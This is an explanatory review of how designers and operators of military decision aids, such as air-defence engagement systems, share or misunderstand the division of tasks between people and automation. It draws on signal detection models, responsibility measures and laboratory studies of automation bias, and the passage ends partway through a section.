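# Shared Understanding of Human and Machine Roles in Military Decision Aids

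## What role allocation is, and what designers and operators need to agree on

Armed forces use automated decision aids to detect objects on radar and sonar, classify them, rank threats or recommend responses so that a person can decide. A decision aid may also act if its operators allow it to. Role allocation is the division of tasks between the people and the machine, including who checks, who may overrule and when the division changes. Designers are everyone who specifies or builds the system, including engineers, contractors and the officials who write its requirements. They settle much of the division, often years before the system enters service. Operators are the crews who use the system and the commanders who act on its output, and they have to work with the division the designers chose. The two groups have a shared understanding if they hold matching beliefs about the allocation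 and the assumptions behind it. Air defence is the clearest example of why a mismatch might matter.

### One track, two engagement modes

Suppose a ground radar picks up an object flying towards a defended airfield. The system opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. It sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and gets no reply. The software classes the object as hostile based on its speed, height and heading, changes its symbol on the operator's screen, and recommends an engagement.

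The engagement mode determines whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire. Under management by consent, the missile launches only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, a countdown starts and the missile launches when it ends unless the operator objects. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) uses these terms for the two modes. The American Patriot missile system has both, and its operators get about 15 seconds to object under management by exception.

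The operator's job differs between the two modes, even though the screen and the person using it can be the same. If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire under consent but fires under exception. Under consent, the operator looks for a reason to shoot and can wait if unsure, at some risk to the airfield. Under exception, the operator must find a reason not to shoot before the countdown ends. A friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set looks much like an attacker, and telling them apart may require a call to another unit, for which fifteen seconds leaves little time.

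Suppose the designers added the second mode only for salvos of ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve shots one by one. A crew leaves it on all day, believing that the software has already ruled out friendly aircraft. The crew and the designers have different beliefs about who is doing the identifying, even though the crew has not misread anything on the screen.

Engineers call the operator's job in the second mode supervisory control. The operator watches an automated process and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army on air-defence command, argues that automation turns operators into supervisors whether or not designers want it to. Designers can choose only whether to prepare for the change. The supervisor's work includes monitoring, intervening, planning,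 instructing the computer and learning from experience how the process behaves, and it needs displays and training that a hand-operated system does not.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants, and experimenters have measured it with several kinds of decision aid. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provided the broader terms misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting automation that would help). *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

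Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the target is. If one track in a thousand is hostile, an aid that always flags it and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the harmless tracks still raises about twenty false alarms for each real one. An operator who starts ignoring the aid may be making a mistake, but it is an understandable one.

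They also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers automate functions, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so a finding that operators relied too much on an aid does not by itself show where the error began.

### Dividing the tasks

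The first formal attempt to say which tasks belong to people and which to machines came from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) credited people with six advantages: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning from cases to a general principle, and exercising judgement. They credited machines with five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work without tiring, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. The group qualified the comparison because nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Parts of it have since dated, as modern target-detection aids are designed to perceive patterns and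 generalise from examples.

Other parts of the same chapter have held up better. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors, because a person watching a machine that seldom fails becomes bored and inattentive, and cannot take over sensibly without having followed the situation for some time before the failure. They preferred to have machines monitor people, at least where safety was at stake. They were fairly sure of this, though they listed it among the hypotheses that still needed testing in real workplaces. If they were right, an engagement mode in which the weapon fires unless somebody objects gives the operator a kind of task that people do poorly.

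Designers sometimes automated whatever the machine could do instead of weighing the two columns against each other. Hawley and colleagues describe this approach and credit it to Chapanis, one of the 1951 group. It leaves people with the residual functions, the tasks that designers have not automated. These may add up to too much work or too little, and even well-motivated operators find it hard to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A subtler problem is that the remaining tasks may not form a coherent job, so operators cannot build a working picture of the process they supervise. Management also fixes some allocations in advance, and performance requirements fix others (nobody would let a computer launch nuclear missiles without human consent). Systematic comparison is useful mainly for the allocations that are still open.

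Operators can share the designers' understanding of the operator's job only if the designers had one. When operators are simply given whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, nobody may ever have worked out what their job should be.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described who does what in finer detail. They split the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which engineers commonly rate on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto. From level 7 it acts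 first and informs the operator afterwards, with less obligation to do so at each level, until at level 10 it ignores the operator.

For the track over the airfield, radar and IFF acquire the information, software analyses it and classes the object as hostile, software selects the engagement, and the launcher carries it out. Switching the engagement mode moves the system from level 5 to level 6 but does not change the automation of the earlier stages. An operator who approves a shot under consent is therefore still approving a classification that software made. Saying that "a human makes the decision" can be accurate for the launch but gives very little information about the identification.

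Automating the analysis stage can make it harder for users to understand the problem. Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two displays for matching missiles to missions. The detailed display gave users too much to do. The graphical display used a search algorithm to narrow the options, but users felt they could not see enough of the problem to understand it. These preliminary results suggest that an aid can leave the decision with a person while removing some of what the person needs to make it.

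The scheme is a good way to write down an allocation, but it is less clear that it predicts what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who want research to move from artificial tasks to problems in real operating environments, accept that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Parasuraman and his co-authors themselves warned that automation changes what people do and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. A chart that moves one task from the human column to the machine column will not show this new work.

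### How a designer's picture reaches an operator

Designers and operators of a military system may never meet. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described how a designer's idea of a system reaches its user indirectly. The designer has one conception of the system, the Design Model, and the user forms another, the User's Model. The user builds this model only from the System Image, which is everything the user encounters, from knobs and displays to manuals and error messages.

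Norman's own refrigerator, for example, had one control labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food, which suggested two independent thermostats. He suspected that it had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, and that the second control divided the cold air between the compartments. Because each adjustment took 24 hours to settle, an owner who believed the labels could adjust the controls for weeks without learning how they worked. In an air-defence system, the word "hostile" beside a track might mislead an operator in the same way. The designer may use it to mean that the object met a set of speed and heading criteria, while the operator may think that a person or system has established whose aircraft it is.

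Norman thought good models were essential for learning and troubleshooting but probably did not matter otherwise, and that expert users could usually manage without them. Shared understanding may therefore matter less during routine use. A crew with a mistaken model may run an aid successfully for months until a track falls outside the routine, so routine success is weak evidence that the crew and the designers understand the aid in the same way.

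Norman's diagram also shows beliefs passing only from designer to user. But designers also hold beliefs about operators, such as how closely they will watch, how much they will know and what they will double-check. Norman wanted designers to base their model on the user's real tasks and abilities, but no display shows a designer whether an operator actually double-checks, so someone has to observe operators to find out.

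### What there is to agree on

Shared understanding means agreeing on at least four things, and a crew can agree on one without agreeing on the others.

Most obviously, designers and operators need to agree on who does each task. Both may say that the operator approves the shot. But the designers may expect the operator to confirm the target's identity by some other means before approving, while the operator assumes the hostile symbol means the target has already been identified. They are both right about who approves the shot, but nobody confirms the target's identity. Hawley and colleagues say operators should always know whether they or the computer are responsible for a given action.

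Operators also make assumptions about the software, such as how well it classifies aircraft that do not answer IFF, and designers make assumptions about how much one operator can supervise. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which people controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. A design that counted on one operator controlling 16 would have relied on a false assumption, and the operators might never have learned of it.

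Designers and operators also need to agree on when the division changes. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of the work at the same time, and trading it, where one takes over from the other. Switching engagement mode is a trade, and crews need to know who may make it, on what grounds, and what should prompt them to take control back. In some designs the computer itself can change the division, for instance when the operator's workload rises, and the operator then needs to know the rule for the change.

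The hardest responsibility to pin down is handling the unexpected. Designers often keep a person in the system for the cases they could not foresee. Hawley and colleagues repeat an objection by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that to notice an automatic system going wrong, the monitor has to know how it should behave, which takes considerable expertise. The designers may be relying on the operator to spot a fault while the operator is relying on the machine to report it. Norman (1989) thought that automation of the time was particularly bad at reporting faults because it did not give the continual feedback that people working together give one another without trying.

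Shared understanding, as used here, is between designers and operators, and the designers are usually absent by the time the mission starts. It is separate from "common ground", though the two are easy to confuse. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) uses "common ground" for the beliefs, assumptions and intentions that members of a team, including the machine, share and keep updating during a mission. Good common ground may make up for some of what designers and operators failed to agree on beforehand.

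### The service that buys the system

A military system adds a third party to the two in Norman's scheme. This is the commissioning service, the army, navy or air force that buys the system, writes the doctrine for it and trains its operators. Operators learn much of what they know about a decision aid from the service's courses and standing orders, so the service writes a large part of the System Image. The service can also change the allocation without changing the equipment. It can order operators to use the automatic engagement mode as the normal one, or forbid them to use it. If it reduces the crew, nobody may be free to make the check that the designers relied on, and if it shortens the course, operators may no longer learn why the check was there. Because of such changes, designers and operators who agreed on the allocation at delivery may disagree about it two years later.

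The service may also be poorly placed to anticipate the problem. McDermott and colleagues report that programme managers, systems engineers and developers in American military procurement are generally unfamiliar with the research on how people and automation work together, and that they have no systematic process for applying it to their designs.

However, operators sometimes have good reason to depart from the designers' intentions. Hawley and colleagues expect every newly automated system to go through a period of debugging, in which people in the field find out what it can do, and they think those people often need to work out their own way of using it. Designers don't anticipate every problem, so a crew that has learned to distrust a certain kind of classification may understand the aid better than the people who built it. In that case, changing the crew's beliefs to match the designers'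 would make things worse.

### Four questions for each case

To find out whether a mismatch did any harm, it helps to ask the same things of every experiment, accident and programme:

1. What did the designers assume the operators would do?
2. What did the operators believe the machine did?
3. Where did the two differ?
4. Did the difference change the outcome, or is another cause enough to explain it?

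The first two questions need different evidence. Requirements, manuals and design records may show what designers assumed, while interviews, training material and behaviour at the console are evidence of what operators believed. An investigator who has evidence only about the operators can easily end up guessing what the designers assumed, and after an accident tends to guess that they intended whatever would have prevented it. The third question should also cover the commissioning service, whose doctrine may differ from both the designers' assumptions and the operators' beliefs.

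Most of the argument is about the fourth. One way to approach it is to ask whether the missile would still have been launched if the crew had shared the designers' understanding exactly. It probably would have if the IFF set was broken, the software misclassified the aircraft and the crew had no other source of information in the time available. In that case, whatever the crew misunderstood about its role made no difference to the outcome. Designers and crew can also agree completely and be wrong. If both believe that the software can tell a returning fighter from an incoming missile, and it cannot, they may shoot down the fighter despite their shared understanding.

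## Formal models of what a misunderstanding about roles costs

A modeller can estimate how many extra mistakes a misunderstanding about roles causes by keeping the sensors, the software and the operator's skill fixed and changing only what one side believes about the other's job. This approximates rerunning an accident with a better-informed crew, which nobody can do in practice. Most models of this kind use signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions under uncertainty.

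### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

An air-defence aid might give every track a score for how hostile it looks. Hostile tracks score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, since a friendly fighter hurrying home can fly much like an attacker. The designers choose a threshold, and the aid flags every track that scores above it. A flagged hostile track is a hit and an unflagged one is a miss. A flagged harmless track is a false alarm and an unflagged one is a correct rejection. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

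Two numbers, sensitivity (d′) and β, describe any detector, human or machine. Sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of hostile and harmless tracks, in standard deviations. It depends on a machine's sensors and software, or on a person's eyesight and training. At a d′ of 0 the detector does no better than chance, and at 3 it seldom confuses the two groups. β gives the position of the threshold. A β of 10 means that a score at the threshold is ten times as common among hostile tracks as among harmless ones. Sensitivity is hard to improve, but a designer can move the threshold by changing one setting.

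The best threshold depends on how rare the threats are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

β* = (harmless tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one track in a hundred is hostile and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best β is 99, a very cautious setting. An aid that catches 95 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones has a β of 1. If its alerts triggered firing automatically, that threshold would make sense only if missing an attacker were 99 times as bad as shooting at something harmless. A designer who chose it for a missile system presumably expected someone to check the alerts before anything was fired.

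### An alarm with a person behind it

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modeled a person checking the output of an automated alarm, with factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms in mind. After an alert, the person may look at the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. Sorkin and Woods treated the alarm and the person as one detection system whose two parts receive noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers at the time usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold was not the best one for the alarm and the person together, and that their joint performance depended heavily on how the person monitored.

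An operator who looks only at alerts can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a miss, so designers can lower the aid's alert threshold and let the operator discard the extra false alarms. This stops working once there are so many alerts that the operator checks each one badly, so Sorkin and Woods wanted designers to take the operator's workload into account. If the operator approves every alert, the aid's threshold is the threshold of the whole system and ought to be much higher. If the operator searches every track regardless of the alerts, a high threshold does less damage, because the operator may find what the aid missed.

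Operators have thresholds too. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) show that an ideal operator uses a low threshold after an alert and a high one when the aid is silent. For the aid just described, with one hostile track in a hundred and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the operator's best β is about 5 after an alert and about 1,900 after silence. The size of the gap depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, so the operator has to know those rates to set it correctly, just as the designer has to know how the operator will monitor.

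Misjudging the difference in ability between an operator and an aid can reduce performance by more than the aid could improve it. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid who each have a d′ (sensitivity) of 1 can together reach about 1.3 at best. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has 1, they can reach at most about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. An operator who trusts a poor aid too much may do worse than with no aid, and one who keeps overruling a very good aid may do worse than the aid alone.

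### An operator who approves everything

In an invented example, an air-defence unit handles 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile. Its aid has the 95 per cent hit rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate given above, so it flags 95 hostile tracks and 495 harmless ones. Because hostile tracks are rare, only about one alert in six is correct.

The designers knew that many alerts would be false and expected the operator to filter them. The operator sees the word "hostile" on the screen, believes the alerts have already been filtered, and approves every one. The unit makes 590 engagements, of which 495 are wrong.

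If an operator using the same aid checks each alert independently, confirming 90 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly confirming 10 per cent of the harmless ones, about 86 engagements are right and 50 are wrong. The check lets roughly nine more attackers through but prevents about 445 wrong engagements. This is far better, but no air force would accept it, because more than a third of the engagements are still against harmless tracks.

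### An operator who looks only at the alerts

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the designers choose a cautious aid, with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. It has nearly the same sensitivity as the first aid (a d′ of about 3.1 against 3.3) and differs mainly in its higher threshold. The designers intend it as a supplement. Operators are to search all 10,000 tracks themselves, and the aid is to catch some of the threats they miss.

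The designers meant operators to search all the tracks in parallel with the aid, but the operators take a quiet screen to mean that nothing is there and check only the alerts. The aid flags 70 of 100 hostile tracks, and the operators confirm 63 of them. No operator looked at 30 of the 37 missed threats. In a full parallel search, a threat escapes only if the aid and the operator both miss it, so 97 are found. That search also produces about 1,035 false alarms, compared with about 5 when operators check only the alerts.

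Whether this misunderstanding did any harm depends on what a false alarm leads to. The full search finds 34 more threats but adds about 30 false alarms for each one. If a false alarm means pointing a camera at something for a few seconds, the operators' mistake is serious. If it means launching a missile, the designers' plan was probably bad, and the operators' misunderstanding led to a better result than following the plan would have.

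The two aids also put numbers on Sorkin and Woods's point about thresholds. Count each missed attacker as 10 penalty points and each wrong engagement as 1:

| What the operator does | Sensitive aid (95% hits, 5% false alarms) | Cautious aid (70% hits, 0.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every alert | 545 | 350 |
| Checks every alert and ignores other tracks | 195 | 375 |

The sensitive aid is clearly better when the operator checks, but the cautious aid is better when the operator approves everything. A designer who picks the sensitive aid because they wrongly believe operators will check adds almost 200 points to the penalty, compared with a designer who knew what operators would do. Either the service can train operators to check, or designers can find out that they don't and move the threshold.

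### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, which is often unrealistic. If both judge a track by its speed, altitude and failure to answer IFF, the operator will probably misjudge the same harmless tracks as the software.

In the extreme case, the operator misjudges every harmless track that the sensitive aid wrongly flags, though neither is less accurate overall. The aid still flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless tracks, and the operator would still misjudge 990 of them, but those 990 now include all 495, so the operator confirms every false alarm. If their misses overlap in the same way, the operator would miss the 5 hostile tracks that the aid missed and another 5 that it caught. The unit then makes 90 correct engagements and 495 wrong ones, which is slightly worse than approving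 every alert, even though the operator examined each one conscientiously, as the designers intended.

A partial overlap in errors is more plausible. If the operator repeats half of the aid's false alarms, there are still about 248 wrong engagements, five times as many as with independent errors. Designers who test the operator and the aid separately would not detect this increase, because the separate error rates haven't changed.

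Overlap also reduces the benefit of combining the cautious aid with a full human search, in this case through shared misses. If the operator's 10 misses are all among the aid's 30, the two together find 90 threats instead of 97, the same number the operator would have found alone.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people. Participants monitored a system for abnormal states with the help of an alarm while doing a tracking task. The information available to the person and the alarm was independent, partly shared or fully dependent. The person and the alarm together performed worse as this overlap increased. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were probably closer to real life. Meyer and Kuchar likewise warn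 that their estimates of an aid's maximum benefit are probably too high because they assumed no overlap.

An instruction to "confirm the identification" is therefore of little use by itself. Designers and operators also have to agree on what information the operator will use to confirm it and whether the aid has already used that information.

### Measuring what the operator contributes

Counting errors shows whether a division of labour works. It does not show how much of the result came from the person, and people often want to know this after something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer designed their responsibility quantification (ResQu) model to measure it. They distinguish role responsibility, meaning the duties somebody has been given, from causal responsibility, meaning how far that person's actions actually determine what happens. Their formula for the second is:

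Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is what the whole system does, such as engaging a track or leaving it alone. The Ys are the machine's measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. The bar means "given". The formula therefore compares the uncertainty about the outcome for somebody who knows all the Ys with the uncertainty for somebody who knows none of them. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human. A value of 0 means that the machine's output fully determines the outcome, and 1 means that it has no bearing on the outcome.

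For an aid that only sorts tracks into targets and non-targets, with the final choice left to the operator, the formula shrinks to:

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

Here X is the operator's choice and Y is the aid's classification. For the invented air-defence unit with the sensitive aid, the measure is 0 for the operator who approves every alert, about 44 per cent for the one who checks independently, and about 1 per cent for the conscientious operator who shares all of the aid's errors. This last operator formally decides every engagement but turns down 5 of 590 alerts, and all 5 of those alerts are correct.

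Douer and Meyer also calculated the values for a perfectly rational operator of an autonomous weapon, assuming that one object in five was a target. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the aid is more than three times as sensitive. They conclude that policies that merely require a "human in the loop" are misleading, because the human may have the authority to decide but almost no effect on the outcome.

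The rational operator's share rises again if the designers and the operator value the outcomes differently. With an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent once their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who is much more worried about hitting a friendly aircraft than the designers were has good reason to overrule a superior detector, because the designers tuned it to different priorities. An observer could easily mistake this for plain distrust of the machine.

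The measure counts influence of any kind. An operator who ignored the aid and tossed a coin for every track would score 100 per cent. A high value is therefore no evidence that the person is helping, and designers who aimed for one might get a worse system.

### A full milk tank

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. An operator who suspects this can walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes.

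The sensor is so reliable that an operator who doubts an alert is nearly always wrong. An alert is correct 99.975 per cent of the time, while operators estimated that they could judge correctly whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator thinks the tank is full after an alert, the chance that it is empty is 99.775 per cent. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless inspection costs 750. If the operator doubts the alert, obeying it has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while inspecting the tank has an expected cost of about 748. The best policy is always to obey, so the sensor determines what the operator does and the operator's ResQu value is zero.

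Douer and colleagues then told five people at the dairy about an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the quality manager and chief financial officer gave similar ratings. Five people is a very small sample, but their disagreement appears to be about roles. The managers thought the operator's job included doubting the alert, while the control-room operator thought the job was to act on it.

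The managers may have had a better case than the zero suggests. The calculation included only two options, obeying the alert and climbing the ladder, but the supervisor pointed out that the operator could also have called him. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a call might well cost less than 11 shekels. The result depends on whether the modeller listed every option the operator had.

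### Time, learning and changing modes

The models simplify the conditions in an operations room. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the standard theory classifies every event as either signal or noise. An enemy transport aircraft flying away from the airfield is hostile, but perhaps not something to shoot at. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that events are independent, whereas attackers often arrive together.

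Douer and Meyer assume that the operator knows how good the aid is and uses that knowledge perfectly. This is their model's most important assumption for a study of shared understanding, and they suggest relaxing it to see what happens when operators underrate the aid or overrate themselves. They also tested the model in the laboratory and report in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) that its predictions correlated strongly with what people did.

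The ResQu value is also an average over many decisions, which makes sense only if the people and the machine behave the same way throughout. This condition fails when a crew is learning, getting tired or switching between engagement modes. An average is also unsuitable for a single event, such as a Patriot battery shooting down a friendly aircraft. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. The first compares the conclusion a rational person would draw from all the available information with the conclusions that person would draw from the machine's information alone and from their own alone. The closer the conclusion from all the information is to the machine-only conclusion, the smaller the human share of responsibility. The second measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given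 what they knew at the time.

Most of these calculations leave out workload, although Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick found in a small simulation that workload changed how much people added to a computer's identifications (*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, 1985). Time is also missing. Douer and Meyer get the same ResQu value for both engagement modes because the operator has the final say in each, but they acknowledge that this holds only if one ignores time.

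Suppose a deadline in the invented example leaves the operator of the sensitive aid, who has independent information, time to check only half of the 590 alerts. Under management by consent, the unchecked alerts never lead to a launch, and the unit engages about 43 hostile tracks and 25 harmless ones. Under management by exception, all the unchecked alerts lead to launches, and the unit engages about 90 hostile tracks and 272 harmless ones. If the designers assumed management by consent but the crew is using management by exception, the unit engages about eleven times as many harmless tracks as the designers expected, even though the aid is the same and the operator checks just as carefully.

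## Controlled experiments with detection and planning aids

People often don't match their reliance on an aid to its error rate, as the ideal operator in a formal model does, even after an experimenter has told them the rate. How much they rely on the aid also depends on when they see its answer and what they think their own job is.

### Finding a soldier in three-quarters of a second

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes two sets of experiments with almost the same task. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides showed a camouflaged soldier, and the students had to say whether one was present. Their aid was a "contrast detector", which they understood to be a program that scanned each photograph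 for contrasts suggesting a person. It showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

In the first experiment, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They knew it was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. They made mistakes on 27 per cent of the slides that the aid got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right, and the pattern was the same however accurate the aid was. Dzindolet and colleagues count mistakes on slides the aid got wrong as misuse and mistakes on slides it got right as disuse, and conclude that misuse was more common.

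The comparison is weaker evidence of misuse than it seems, because anyone who gives a useful aid any weight will make more mistakes when it is wrong. A student who copied the 90 per cent aid on every slide would score as an extreme case of misuse, yet would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. If the averages held for each group, students with that aid were wrong about 14 per cent of the time and would have done better to copy it. Students with the 60 per cent aid were wrong about 19 per cent of the time, but would have been wrong 40 per cent of the time if they had copied it. These estimates are rough, because the researchers derived their error rates from signal detection curves instead of counting mistakes. But they suggest that the students' real problem was relying on a poor aid about as much as on a good one.

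In the second set of experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's answer. After the last slide, the researchers told some of them how many mistakes they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, earning a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Of those who had just learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

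Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since people who see an answer before they look can rely on it instead of searching for themselves. But the two groups also faced different choices. The first took advice on each slide, while the second had to decide whether to hand over the whole job. Someone may be glad of help with each slide and still refuse to be replaced. A commander deciding whether to allow an automatic engagement mode faces something more like the second choice, so results from advice-giving aids may not apply.

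People may also be slow to revise such a choice. In an experiment by Lee and Moray that Dzindolet and colleagues summarise, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time, and one subsystem failed periodically. They rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. Designers may therefore be wrong to expect operators to take back control as soon as something goes wrong.

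Some errors have little to do with people's beliefs about roles. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes tests of an infantry rifle with an aid for telling friend from enemy, which was right either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. The number of friendly targets that participants engaged varied significantly with the aid's reliability and with how well they could see, but the number of threats they missed did not.

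### Explaining the aid's mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested whether explaining an aid helps operators who misjudge it because they don't understand it. They ran three studies with students at Cameron University, again using slides of Fort Sill. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who got the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

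The explanation therefore raised trust whether or not it was warranted. It would have improved decisions when the aid performed better than the student and made them worse when it did not.

Students who know that a detector works by contrast can understand why it might mistake a shadow for a soldier. Without that explanation, they see an error no person would make and take it as proof that the program is broken. But the explanation doesn't tell them how often the program makes this mistake. It would be more useful if it helped them recognise the slides on which to ignore the aid, though three-quarters of a second leaves little time for that.

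A service that teaches its crews why an aid fails could have the same problem. The crews would agree with the designers about how the aid works but might still overrule it at the wrong times.

### Telling people that checking is their job

The clearest test of what operators believe about their own role comes from civil aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map.

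In the first study, half of the 80 students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84.

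On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. This over-reliance did not come from overestimating the aid's accuracy, since students guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

What the students thought the aid was for may have mattered more. After the session, Skitka asked them whether the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The more strongly they agreed, the more unannounced events they had missed (a correlation of 0.44) and the more wrong recommendations they had followed (0.66). They had all received the same instructions, but some apparently came to believe that watching the gauges was the aid's job. The correlations don't show which came first, since students who knew they had done badly may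 have blamed the aid afterwards.

Skitka's second study varied the instructions themselves. It had 144 students, working alone or in pairs, and three versions of the training:

| What the experimenter told the students | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's recommendations | 3.84 |
| They must check every recommendation | 3.31 |
| They must check every recommendation, and people with such aids tend to make two particular kinds of error | 2.59 |

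Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every recommendation made no difference. Adding a second crew member to share responsibility for monitoring didn't help either, although services often add a second person as a safeguard. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

The experimenter explicitly told the second group that checking was their job, and they still followed more than half of the wrong recommendations. Designers and operators can evidently agree on who should check without the checking getting done. Teaching people how they were likely to fail at checking helped, but those people still followed 43 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

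This is nearly the reverse of what happened with the slides. Explaining why the aid made mistakes led students to rely on it more, while explaining why people make mistakes led them to rely on it less. The tasks differed, so confirming this contrast would take a single experiment with both explanations. If it holds, operator courses should spend at least as much time on the operator's predictable errors as on the machine's.

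Few experimenters have varied the operator's role in this way. More often they vary how good they say the aid is. For example, Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reports that people were more likely to confirm a false target when the system that flagged it was labelled "expert". Bliss and colleagues had earlier found, according to Dzindolet and colleagues, that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely to ignore it after false alarms.

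In a more direct test, two groups would use the same air-defence aid. The experimenter would tell one group that the software had already ruled out friendly aircraft and the other that the operator had to rule them out, then count each group's wrong engagements. None of these researchers ran that experiment, so estimates of the harm from this misunderstanding still come mainly from models.

### What people think they contribute

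At least in a simple task, researchers can compare how much operators think they contribute with how much they actually do. Douer and Meyer tested their responsibility measure, which estimates how much of an outcome is due to the person, in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with the help of classification systems of varying ability. The researchers calculated how much a perfectly rational person would have contributed, measured how much participants actually contributed, and asked them how much they thought they had contributed.

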